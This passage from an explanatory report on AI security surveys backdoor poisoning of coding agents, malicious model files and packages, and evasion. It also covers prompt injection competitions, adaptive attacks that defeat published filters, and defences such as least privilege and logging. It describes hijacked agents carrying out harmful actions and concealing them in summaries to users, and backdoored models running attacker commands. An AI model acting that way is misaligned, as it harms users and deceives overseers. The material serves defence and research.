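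Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any folder path containing the name "anthropic", which would occur naturally on that company's computers. They also compared two kinds of poisoned text. "Demonstrations" were fake chat transcripts in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command. "Declarations" were ordinary technical documents, such as forum answers or notes on a software change, that stated the rule linking the trigger to the command as a fact.

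The table gives results for the largest model at the end of training. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt contained the malicious command.

| Trigger | Declarations | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Folder path | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare punctuation | 10.5% | 0.0% |

The success rate for a single attempt is lower, but an attacker whose trigger comes up every day needs only one success. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also matched clean models on standard tests of ability, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. Testing before fine-tuning would not have helped much either, because the backdoor had little effect until the model learned to hold a conversation. The later stages of training barely reduced that effect.

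Success with the folder path rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, although they could not afford to test this. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using poisoned data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. The trends may differ because the two attacks taught different types of behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning examples can shift a general preference, but they are unlikely to contain the trigger, so training on them is unlikely to remove the rule attached to it.

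The agent backdoor also needed far more poison than the gibberish one. Judging by Hu and colleagues' figures, 0.1% of their data was about 500,000 documents. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues estimate, an attacker would have to post more than 12 million comments to get that many into a dataset. With 2,500 documents and the punctuation trigger, the backdoor fired on 1.4% of prompts in a single run, but another run with 20 times as much poison produced only 0.8%, so neither number is reliable. The danger from a few hundred or a few thousand poisoned documents is therefore well established for gibberish backdoors, but not for backdoors in agents that run commands.

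Developers can filter their data, but Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch nearly all of the poison, since a small amount is enough for an attack to work. Fake transcripts are easy to recognise by their format, but declarations look like normal documentation, and a folder path is not suspicious in itself. Souly and colleagues cite another study in which the trigger never appears in the training data. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend giving less weight to anonymous web text and adding a runtime defence that checks an agent's commands before they run.

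### Poisoned pre-trained models

An attacker can fine-tune a copy of an open model on examples that plant a backdoor, then upload it to a model hub such as Hugging Face under a name that resembles the original. The attacker does not need to get past anyone's data filters to do this.

Model signing makes this kind of impersonation harder. The publisher computes a hash of the model's files and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the key's owner signed exactly those files. If the retailer knows the real developer's public key, it can reject an altered copy. However, if the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned web text that planted a backdoor, the signed model will contain the backdoor and still pass the check.

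Signing also fails if an attacker gets inside the publisher's production process. The best-known example is the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds. Hackers put malicious code into one of the company's software updates and so gained access to thousands of networks, according to *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC).

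A careful customer may therefore want to examine the model itself, but this is difficult because the customer usually has neither the training data nor any idea what the trigger might be. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, addresses this situation and criticises earlier defences for assuming that the defender knows much more.

Microsoft has developed a scanner for models whose weights are available, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe. It uses three observations about backdoored models:

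- They tend to memorise the poisoned examples. Prompting them with the special markers that structure a conversation can make them repeat fragments of those examples, including the trigger.
- They process the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and their output becomes much more predictable when it appears.
- They often respond to incomplete or corrupted versions of the trigger, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase.

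The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, then tests suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) covers tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The company calls the scanner effective and says it raises few false alarms, but the announcement gives no detection rates. Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways is harder to find.

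Triggers based on meaning rather than a fixed phrase may be even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test on a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This is evidence against relying on memorised text alone, though it is not a test of Microsoft's complete scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out meaning-based triggers from a model's internal activity, assuming they already knew what the backdoor did. Their approach worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

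Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that analyses a model's weights without running the model and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When Khilar trained models specifically to evade the method, the overall ranking no longer put the trigger first, although traces of it remained in the weights. An attacker who knows how another scanner works can probably evade it too, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

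Customers can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) does this by deliberately adding new backdoors. It reports that the known and unknown backdoors then cluster together inside the model, so further fine-tuning to disable the known ones also weakens the others. This reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41% across several benchmarks. The customer has to be able to retrain the model, and that rate may still be too high for an agent that can issue refunds.

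### Model files and packages that run code

Deserialization attacks, which NIST's current taxonomy leaves out, exploit the way a model file is loaded, not what the model has learned. A pickle file is a small program that rebuilds the model in memory, so an attacker can add an instruction that runs any command on the computer when someone loads the file.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) cites malicious models on Hugging Face that stole login credentials, collected details about the victim's system or gave the attacker remote control of it. It also cites a study that found the rate of malicious model uploads to the site rose fivefold in a year. Almost all of these models used pickle.

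The simplest defence is a format that cannot contain instructions. Hugging Face released one, SafeTensors, in 2022. It stores only the model's numbers, and independent auditors have reviewed its security. But Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face still contained pickle files in March 2025, and 21% of models were available only as pickle. People often keep an old pickle file next to the SafeTensors version, so a user can still load the wrong one. SafeTensors also does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because a poisoned number looks the same as any other.

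Scanners offer some protection to people who still need pickle. They check a file against a list of dangerous functions, so they miss any that aren't listed. Kellas and colleagues made two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. One model used unlisted functions, and the other called listed functions indirectly. Scanners also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner flagged a harmless language model with more than a million downloads.

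PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, takes the opposite approach with a loader that permits only functions on an approved list. This is safer but blocks some legitimate models. Of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that the loader rejected. Some library developers respond by turning the loader off, which removes the protection for all their users.

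PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses each library's source code to list the functions that library's models need, and blocks everything else. In a test, it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. Because the other fifth failed to load, users would still be tempted to switch it off. An attacker might also build an attack entirely from permitted functions, although this is harder.

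Attackers can also target the libraries around a model. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. According to Plexal and GCSCC, it imitated a real component of PyTorch and stole data from the computers of people who installed it. They also report that in 2025 someone compromised a widely used package that handles logins for AI tools and republished it with malicious files, which let attackers run code on developers' machines. However, they label this case a "vulnerability", which normally means an accidental flaw, so it is unclear whether an attacker really replaced the package.

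Developers can reduce this risk by recording the exact version and hash of every package they use, so that the installer refuses anything else. This would stop someone from silently replacing a package the retailer has approved. It wouldn't help if the approved version was malicious from the start. The retailer also still has to approve new versions regularly to get security fixes, and its engineers may not know everything they install. Plexal and GCSCC note that automated build systems fetch packages and scripts from public registries in the background, and that different teams or vendors may maintain each stage.

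### Compromised hosted services

If the retailer calls a model through an API, it never loads the model's files, so malware in those files cannot infect its systems. But it also has no weights to scan, and an attacker who compromises the provider could affect all of the provider's customers at once.

Plexal and GCSCC describe several weaknesses in the connection between a service and its customers, which an attacker may be able to exploit without reaching the provider. The attacker could publish a convenient-looking library for calling the API that secretly copies the data passing through it. They could also intercept calls and change the answers, or exploit an integration that has more permissions than it needs. Connections that employees set up without telling the security team are especially dangerous because nobody monitors them. Plexal and GCSCC present these as scenarios and name no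 actual incidents, so the evidence is weaker than for malicious files and packages.

They recommend authenticating every connection, logging what third-party components do, and controlling changes to source code so that employees cannot add unapproved libraries. Authentication can show that an answer came from the real provider, but not that the provider's model is sound. Logs may reveal customer data going to an unfamiliar address, but they are much less likely to reveal a backdoor in the provider's model, because the backdoor may produce one strange answer among millions of normal ones.

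Fine-tuning through an API brings back some of the risks of training. Souly and colleagues used poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though OpenAI controlled the model and the training software. The retailer is therefore responsible for checking its own fine-tuning data, whoever runs the training.

### Exposure under different ways of obtaining a model

GCSCC's *AI Supply Chain*, a web page on the centre's research, states that risks differ significantly between organisations that train models on their own premises, those that host pre-trained models and those that rely on third-party APIs. Plexal and GCSCC describe this as a trade-off. An organisation that builds its own system can see more of the data and the model, while one that uses an API gets a simpler product but depends on a provider whose work it cannot inspect. The table applies this distinction to the attacks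 above.

| Source of the model | Main ways in for an attacker | What the organisation can check | What it usually cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains its own | Web data, labelling contractors, training libraries, hardware | Data sources, training code, finished weights | Every document in a web-scale dataset |
| Hosts a pre-trained model | Poisoned weights, malicious model files, libraries that run the model | Signatures, file formats, weights | The original training data |
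| Calls an API | The provider and its suppliers, libraries for calling the API, the connection | Its own software and permissions, logs, answers | Weights, training data, the provider's systems |

Organisations lower in the table have fewer components to protect, but the number that can harm them may not be smaller. A retailer that uses an API is still exposed to poisoned web data if the provider trained on it, though it may benefit from the provider's much larger security team. Neither GCSCC nor Plexal measured how often each type of organisation is attacked, so their work does not establish which option is safest overall.

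Their survey suggests that many organisations don't know what they depend on. Of the 18 respondents, 14 (78%) said their organisation had limited or only partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and five (28%) reported changing vendors over concerns about trust or compliance. But the sample was small and covered only 13 organisations. The respondents were also participants in a workshop on AI supply chains, and several worked for security or defence companies, so they are probably better informed than the average customer.

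GCSCC adds that a few providers dominate important parts of the supply chain. If thousands of companies build on the same model, one successful attack on its developer could harm all of them, and each company's own precautions would do little to prevent it.

Plexal and GCSCC recommend AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) to improve visibility. An AIBOM lists the models, datasets, libraries and other components in a system, ideally with each one's version, origin and hash. For example, when news of the torchtriton package came out, a company with AIBOMs could have searched them to find affected systems instead of inspecting every machine. Some countries already require similar lists for ordinary software.

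An AIBOM records what is in a system but does not test whether any of it is harmful. GCSCC's preliminary research, based on interviews with people behind the main initiatives, describes such lists as "necessary but not sufficient". One obstacle is that there is no comprehensive global database of AI vulnerabilities. A company can check whether anyone has reported a flaw in a software library, but it may have nowhere to look up a dataset or a set of weights. Another obstacle is that it is difficult to verify every component's integrity.

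Provenance records have a related weakness when the data comes from the web. They can show that a page came from a reputable newspaper's website on a certain date, and a hash can show that the saved copy is unchanged, but both will be accurate even if an attacker wrote one of the page's reader comments. To exclude such text, a developer has to record who wrote each part of a page or remove the comments before training.

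## Runtime attacks and the defences against them

Someone with no access to the retailer's training data, model files or suppliers can still attack its systems once they are running. The retailer can do more about these attacks than about a poisoned model, because it runs the filters, sets the tools' permissions and keeps the logs.

### Evasion

An evasion attack has to change an input without spoiling whatever makes it useful. A thief who adjusts an order to get past the fraud detector still needs the goods to arrive. Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks of this kind on spam filters back to 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to calculate such changes for neural networks and simpler models. One group posed this problem:

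minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

Here x is the original input, δ is the change to it, ‖δ‖ is the size of that change, f is the model's prediction and t is the label the attacker wants. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output, and keep making the changes that move the output towards t. In an image, the final change may be too faint for a person to notice.

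Attackers who don't have the model's parameters can use its outputs instead. Some methods use the confidence score for each prediction, while others need only the final label. Recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Researchers also got past Proofpoint's email protection by training a copy of its model and studying the copy.

The victim of evasion can no longer rely on the model's decisions. ID.me runs a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to check people claiming unemployment benefits. Vassilev and colleagues report that it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures and videos of someone else. The figure does not show how many attempts succeeded, but some did. US prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had worn wigs to get fake driving licences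 verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

Some evasion techniques, such as wearing a wig, require no mathematics. Researchers found similarly simple techniques when they studied a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, they identified 100 evasive ones, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images. A defence against tiny calculated changes may therefore miss the attacks that criminals actually use.

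Vassilev and colleagues consider three kinds of defence promising. In adversarial training, developers generate evasive inputs during training and teach the model their correct labels. This takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common prediction. For some inputs, developers can then prove that no change below a certain size will alter the result, but a wig is a much bigger change than these proofs cover. Formal verification proves properties of the model's output directly, but it also requires a lot of computation.

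Many other defences seemed effective until researchers designed attacks specifically for them. One team defeated 10 methods of detecting evasive inputs, and another defeated 13 published defences. Researchers have since done much the same to defences for language models.

### Direct prompting attacks

A direct prompting attack requires only access to the chat window. The owner loses control over what the system produces, and if the system has tools, other customers may lose data or money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes several common techniques. Attackers imitate the system prompt or the model's own reasoning, or announce a new session with different rules. Each technique makes a user's message resemble text that would normally carry more authority.

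These observations come from a competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, held in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. In one, the attacker posed as a patient and tried to get an AI medical assistant to disclose someone else's records. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, including at least once against every model.

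Indirect prompt injection, which works through third-party material, succeeded far more often than direct attacks through the chat window. The per-session success rates were 27.1% and 5.7%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, they were 36.8% and 4.2%. The gap is large enough to take seriously, although this is not a controlled comparison because participants chose their own methods and targets.

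Gray Swan then reran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. One query was enough to make a model break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten queries were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models. Because each attack had already worked on at least one model, the results show how well existing attacks transfer to other models. An attacker starting from nothing would probably take longer.

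### Indirect prompt injection and the shared channel

An attacker can use indirect prompt injection without an account with the retailer, as long as they can write something its chatbot will read. The victim is usually an innocent user whose data and permissions the chatbot is using at the time.

Prompt injection exploits the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The model predicts what follows the combined sequence of tokens, and nothing in this process identifies which instruction came from the recruiter and which from the candidate.

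Vassilev and colleagues illustrate this cause well by comparison with SQL injection. A website is open to SQL injection if it builds a database command by pasting in whatever a customer types, such as a surname. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the database a command with a gap in it and send the surname separately. The database then treats the surname only as a value, even if it looks like a command.

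David C, a technical director at the UK's NCSC, wrote in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists for language models. Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model makes no such distinction. Developers can mark the retrieved text and train the model to give it less weight, but the marks are just more tokens in the same sequence. The training makes the model likely to follow the right instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will.

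He prefers to think of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into using permissions that the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". Organisations should therefore reduce the likelihood and the impact of attacks, and avoid language models where they cannot accept the remaining risk. He fears a repeat of the years around 2010, when SQL injection peaked because websites had adopted databases before the defences.

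David C says there may never be a complete fix, but he does not prove that one is impossible, and his argument concerns current models. The practical advice holds either way, because the retailer has to protect the chatbot it is running now.

### Extraction and resource exhaustion

Query access is also enough for attacks that extract training data, the system prompt or documents from a RAG database. An attacker can even copy the retailer's model by sending it a very large number of questions, recording the answers and training another model on them. OWASP's *Input threats*, a page of its guidance on AI security, classifies this as a form of "model exfiltration".

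One defence is to limit what a model's outputs reveal. Models are often more confident about records that were in their training data, so a hospital can make membership inference harder by hiding its model's confidence scores. Hiding scores does little to protect a chatbot, whose answers are long and detailed by design. OWASP therefore also recommends limiting the sensitive data in a system, since a chatbot cannot reveal a supplier's confidential prices if it has no access to them.

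Resource exhaustion also requires only query access. The attacker sends many requests, or a few that need unusually large amounts of computation, and the service becomes slow or unavailable for other customers. If the retailer pays its model provider by usage, it also pays for the attack. OWASP recommends a limit on each user, and another on total use because an attacker may have many accounts. For agents, it adds cumulative limits across a chain of tool calls, since one request can start a long and expensive loop. However, an attacker can lock out everyone else by deliberately reaching the limit on total use.

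### Attacks that stay hidden from the user

Gray Swan ran a second competition to measure how often attackers could hijack an agent without the user noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which an agent read an email, web page or file containing the attacker's text. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to carry out a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, conceal it in its final answer. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary to the user.

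The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are from 2025, and newer models resist attacks better.

These percentages are easy to misread in two ways. First, they count attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 withstood 99.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants still found at least one successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. Second, they leave out attacks that worked but were visible to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases it also met the other conditions, such as concealment. Multiplying the two gives the published rate:

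0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085

However, attacking was easier in the competition than it usually is in practice, because participants could see the conversation that preceded the injected text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks that have one turn to succeed, not as an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week bug bounty in which people attack production agent software. Reflection co-sponsors the bounty and has entered its own model. The results should be more informative about deployed products than tests with simulated tools would be.

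### Testing defences against adaptive attackers

A fixed set of known attacks is a poor test of a defence, because developers can tune the defence to those attacks. An adaptive attacker tries an attack, observes the result and revises the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks came from reinforcement learning, automated search, gradient methods and a contest with more than 500 participants. The table gives results for the automated attacks on some of the prompt injection defences.

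| Approach | Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating text | Spotlighting | Marks which parts of the input to trust | Above 95% |
| Separating text | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Flags text that looks like an injection | 71% |
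| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Flag text that looks like an injection | Above 90% |
| Hidden check | MELON | Runs the agent again on a dummy task and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The original tests differed, so the table does not rank the defences, but it does show how little the fixed tests had revealed. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Human participants also got past every defence they faced. They collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search.

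Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and information. When they attacked a filter, for instance, the search software had access to the filter's confidence score, which few outsiders would have.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested a weaker attacker, who sees only whether an attack succeeded and revises it only six times. The attacker does not know which defence is in use, and one injected text has to work for several different user requests. Even so, the success rate against a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by PIGuard was 28.0%, up from zero with fixed attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, it reached 4.6%. The filter's value therefore depends heavily on the model behind it and on what attackers can observe. The retailer should not make its filter's scores public.

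Filters also block legitimate text. When no attack was present, PIGuard and Protect AI reduced agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half. A retailer might accept that loss for an agent that issues refunds, but probably not for one that answers questions about opening hours.

Filters can check outputs as well as inputs. An output filter might stop an email that contains another customer's order history, even if nobody noticed the instruction that produced it. It is less useful when the harmful action looks normal, such as marking an email as read.

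David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because attackers can keep rewording an instruction. He still recommends marking untrusted text because it makes attacks harder. The results for Spotlighting are compatible with this advice. A defence that fails against a determined attacker may still stop a careless one, and Nasr and colleagues make a similar point about filters.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

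Training has improved since those tests. Fewer than 1% of the attacks that Gray Swan's contestants developed on other models succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reasons to doubt that developers have nearly solved the problem.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out an ordinary task and an attacker tries to make it call an unrelated tool. For example, an agent booking a tutoring session might receive a hidden instruction to record someone's vital signs. The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. They share notes and their best attempts, and each can test up to 20 texts, for a total of 320. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model withstood every attempt when the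 attacking agents used Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study.

| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacker's ability made a large difference. When the attacking agents used Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario. A model that passes a test today may therefore fail it once attackers have better models, even if the defended system has not changed.

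These figures do not predict how often real attacks will succeed. The unrelated actions were mostly harmless, and a model might follow a harmless stray instruction but refuse a dangerous one. Kurakin and colleagues chose mostly harmless actions to separate resistance to injection from knowledge of what is dangerous. They also switched off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models, and the attacking agents received a score after each attempt.

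In a separate test with those outside defences on, GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash and succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. This rate is much lower, but the scenarios, the attacker and the number of attempts all differed, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from the defences.

### Limiting what an agent can do

If the retailer cannot reliably prevent injection, it can limit the damage by following the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the permissions it needs. David C recommends a simple version from a discussion between two developers on X. While a model processes someone's text, it should have no more permissions than that person. A chatbot reading a public review would then have no access to the refund tool, whatever the review contained. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so the attacker gains no extra permissions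 by persuading the model.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats injection in agents with tools as an authorisation problem. If the agent is not allowed to carry out the malicious instructions, it does not matter whether software recognises them.

Ma and colleagues tested four defences that limit an agent's actions. Progent restricts tool calls to those that fit the user's request and updates its rules during the task. DRIFT works similarly but also uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the task. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from, so that an untrusted document cannot supply, say, the account number for a payment.

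Adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against an agent using GPT-4o-mini with no defence. Progent reduced this to 7.7% and DRIFT to 6.4%. CaMeL was the most effective overall. Strict limits sometimes also block what the user wants, so the defences lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks. DRIFT lowered it by 18 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and by 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent lowered it by at most 7. CaMeL caused the largest drop on four of the five models.

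The wording of the user's request also mattered. Ma and colleagues compared three kinds of request: those that specify everything ("change my address to..."), those that leave details to a document ("pay the bill in this file") and those that leave the action itself open ("do everything on my to-do list"). With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3%, 63.9% and 87.5% of the time. Open requests make injection easy to disguise because the attacker can write the malicious action as another item on the list. PIGuard let through 54.2% of adaptive attacks on open requests, compared with 17.3% on fully specified ones. With Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the rate never exceeded 11% for any type of request.

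This is the best evidence so far for limiting actions rather than filtering text, but it has gaps. The attacker did not know which defence was in place, and one who did might do better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* points out that developers have mostly tested such defences on fixed attacks, just as they once tested filters, and calls confidence in them premature. *AutoDojo* and ROPE share some authors, so the results need independent confirmation. Every defence of this kind also depends on correct rules. If the retailer's rules let the chatbot refund any order, an attacker can have a refund sent to the wrong person without breaking them.

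### Repeated attempts and rate limits

A filter that stops 99% of attempts sounds strong, but attackers can try many times. Suppose someone sends 100 attempts and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that the filter stops them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

An attacker facing a filter that stops 99% of attempts is more likely than not to succeed within 69 attempts. A filter that stops 99.9% only delays this, since 1,000 attempts would give the attacker about a 63% chance of success.

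Real attempts are not independent, however. The general formula is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀₀)

Here p₁ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ is the chance that the second succeeds if the first has failed, and so on. If someone sends the same text 100 times and the filter always gives the same result, every value after p₁ is zero and the overall chance of success stays at 1%. If the attacker learns from failures, the later values rise. With 1% for each of the first 50 attempts and 5% for each of the rest, the overall chance is about 95%. The 63% figure can therefore be much too high or much too low.

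Kurakin and colleagues directly measured the effect of learning. In one experiment, Gemini 4 Argon, starting with no stored strategies, attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash. The target resisted 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios when the attacking agents could not carry lessons from one scenario to the next, but in 5% when they could save and reuse each successful strategy.

Human attackers reuse successful attacks too. Dziemian and colleagues found that one participant had used a single template, which presents the conversation as a simulation, in 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Attacks also carry over between models. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. An attacker can therefore test attacks elsewhere and use only a proven one against the retailer.

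This weakens rate limits, which OWASP recommends partly to slow experimentation. A limit on each account makes direct attacks, extraction and query-based evasion slower and more expensive, and gives the retailer time to notice them. It does nothing about attempts on a different system, and little against an injected review, because every customer whose question retrieves the review triggers the attack again from a separate, innocent account.

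### Human approval, logging and response

The retailer can require a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as a large refund. Dziemian and colleagues showed that a hijacked agent can give a normal-looking summary, so the approval screen should take the amount and the recipient from the tool call itself. Requiring approval for every action is impractical, and people who face constant requests may stop reading them. Checking afterwards is not an easy substitute, because the records of an agent's actions are, according to Dziemian and colleagues, too long and complex for users to inspect effectively.

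Software can search those records more easily if they contain the right information. OWASP recommends logging each tool call with its arguments, the identity that made it and whether a person approved it. For RAG systems, it recommends recording which passages the software placed in the model's input, a hash of each passage, and who added or changed each document. If the chatbot sends an address to a stranger, investigators can find the passage that caused it and the account that wrote it. The log should contain identifiers rather than the passages themselves, because confidential text could also leak from a full copy. The agent should not be able to alter the log.

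Logs can also give early warning. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. But an attack already proven on another system may not produce these failures.

Once monitoring software detects an attack, it has to stop an agent that may still be working. OWASP advises doing this outside the agent, by revoking its credentials, removing its tools or isolating its session, so that the stop works even if the agent doesn't follow instructions. For the retailer, this means a switch that immediately disables refunds while the chatbot continues to answer questions. Automatic responses need some limits, because a false alarm would cut off genuine customers.

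## Attacks that cross the line between supply and runtime

The divide between supply-side and runtime threats combines two questions: whether the attacker acts before or during the system's use, and whether the attack comes through an outside supplier. The answers often go together, because suppliers mostly deliver before launch and hostile strangers mostly appear after it, but all four combinations are possible.

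| | Through an outside supplier | Not through a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | The retailer downloads a poisoned model | An employee poisons the retailer's own fine-tuning data |
| During use | The retailer's agent loads a malicious tool while handling a request | A customer types a hostile prompt |

The poisoned model is a supply-side threat and the hostile prompt is a runtime threat. The dishonest employee is also a supply-side threat, because the system is built from the data, but checking vendors and signatures won't stop someone who already works for the retailer. The retailer needs to limit who can change the data and record each change. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have designed backdoors that are impossible to detect in a finished model. If these prove practical, preventing insider attacks will matter more, because nobody could find the backdoor afterwards.

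The malicious tool is a problem for the opposite reason. An outside company wrote it, so the retailer would normally vet it before buying. But the agent chose it during a conversation, so there was no purchase to prompt that vetting.

The table also depends on who counts as a supplier. Here, a supplier is someone who provides a component, such as a dataset, model or tool, so a stranger who posts a product review does not count. *SOK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, uses the term much more broadly, calling anyone who plants material where an agent will fetch it a "runtime supplier". By that definition, indirect prompt injection is a supply chain attack, and almost all the remaining runtime attacks come from the system's own users.

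### Backdoors that need a trigger

Vassilev and colleagues say that a backdoor attacker must control both the training data, to plant the backdoor, and the inputs to the deployed model, to trigger it.

That requirement is too strict if the trigger is common. Vassilev and colleagues mention face recognition research that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. An innocent person wearing the right sunglasses could set off such a backdoor. The folder path that Hu and colleagues used would also appear without the attacker's help. A common trigger saves the attacker work, but it also makes the backdoor more likely to fire during testing, when someone may notice it.

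The trigger can also come from a third party. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which the Washington think tank sent to NIST, describes triggers hidden in the public submissions and contractor documents that federal agencies process. A prompt injection filter might miss such a trigger, because the trigger could be a harmless-looking phrase with no instruction.

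The defender has two chances to stop the attack, by keeping the backdoor out of the model or by blocking the trigger at runtime. After an incident, poison forensics can trace the misbehaviour to the training examples that caused it. The retailer could use this on its own fine-tuning data, but not on the pre-training data of a model it rents.

Sometimes the customer unknowingly activates the attack. To run a model on cheaper hardware, many organisations quantise it, which means storing its parameters less precisely, for example as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can prepare a model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after quantisation. The attacker's work is finished before the retailer downloads the model. If the retailer's engineers test only the original and then quantise it, they will miss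 the attack, so they need to test the version that will run.

### Poisoned documents and memories

Vassilev and colleagues class a poisoned document in a RAG database as indirect prompt injection, but the document can last as long as poisoned training data. The attacker plants it once, and a chatbot may retrieve it for months whenever a customer asks a matching question.

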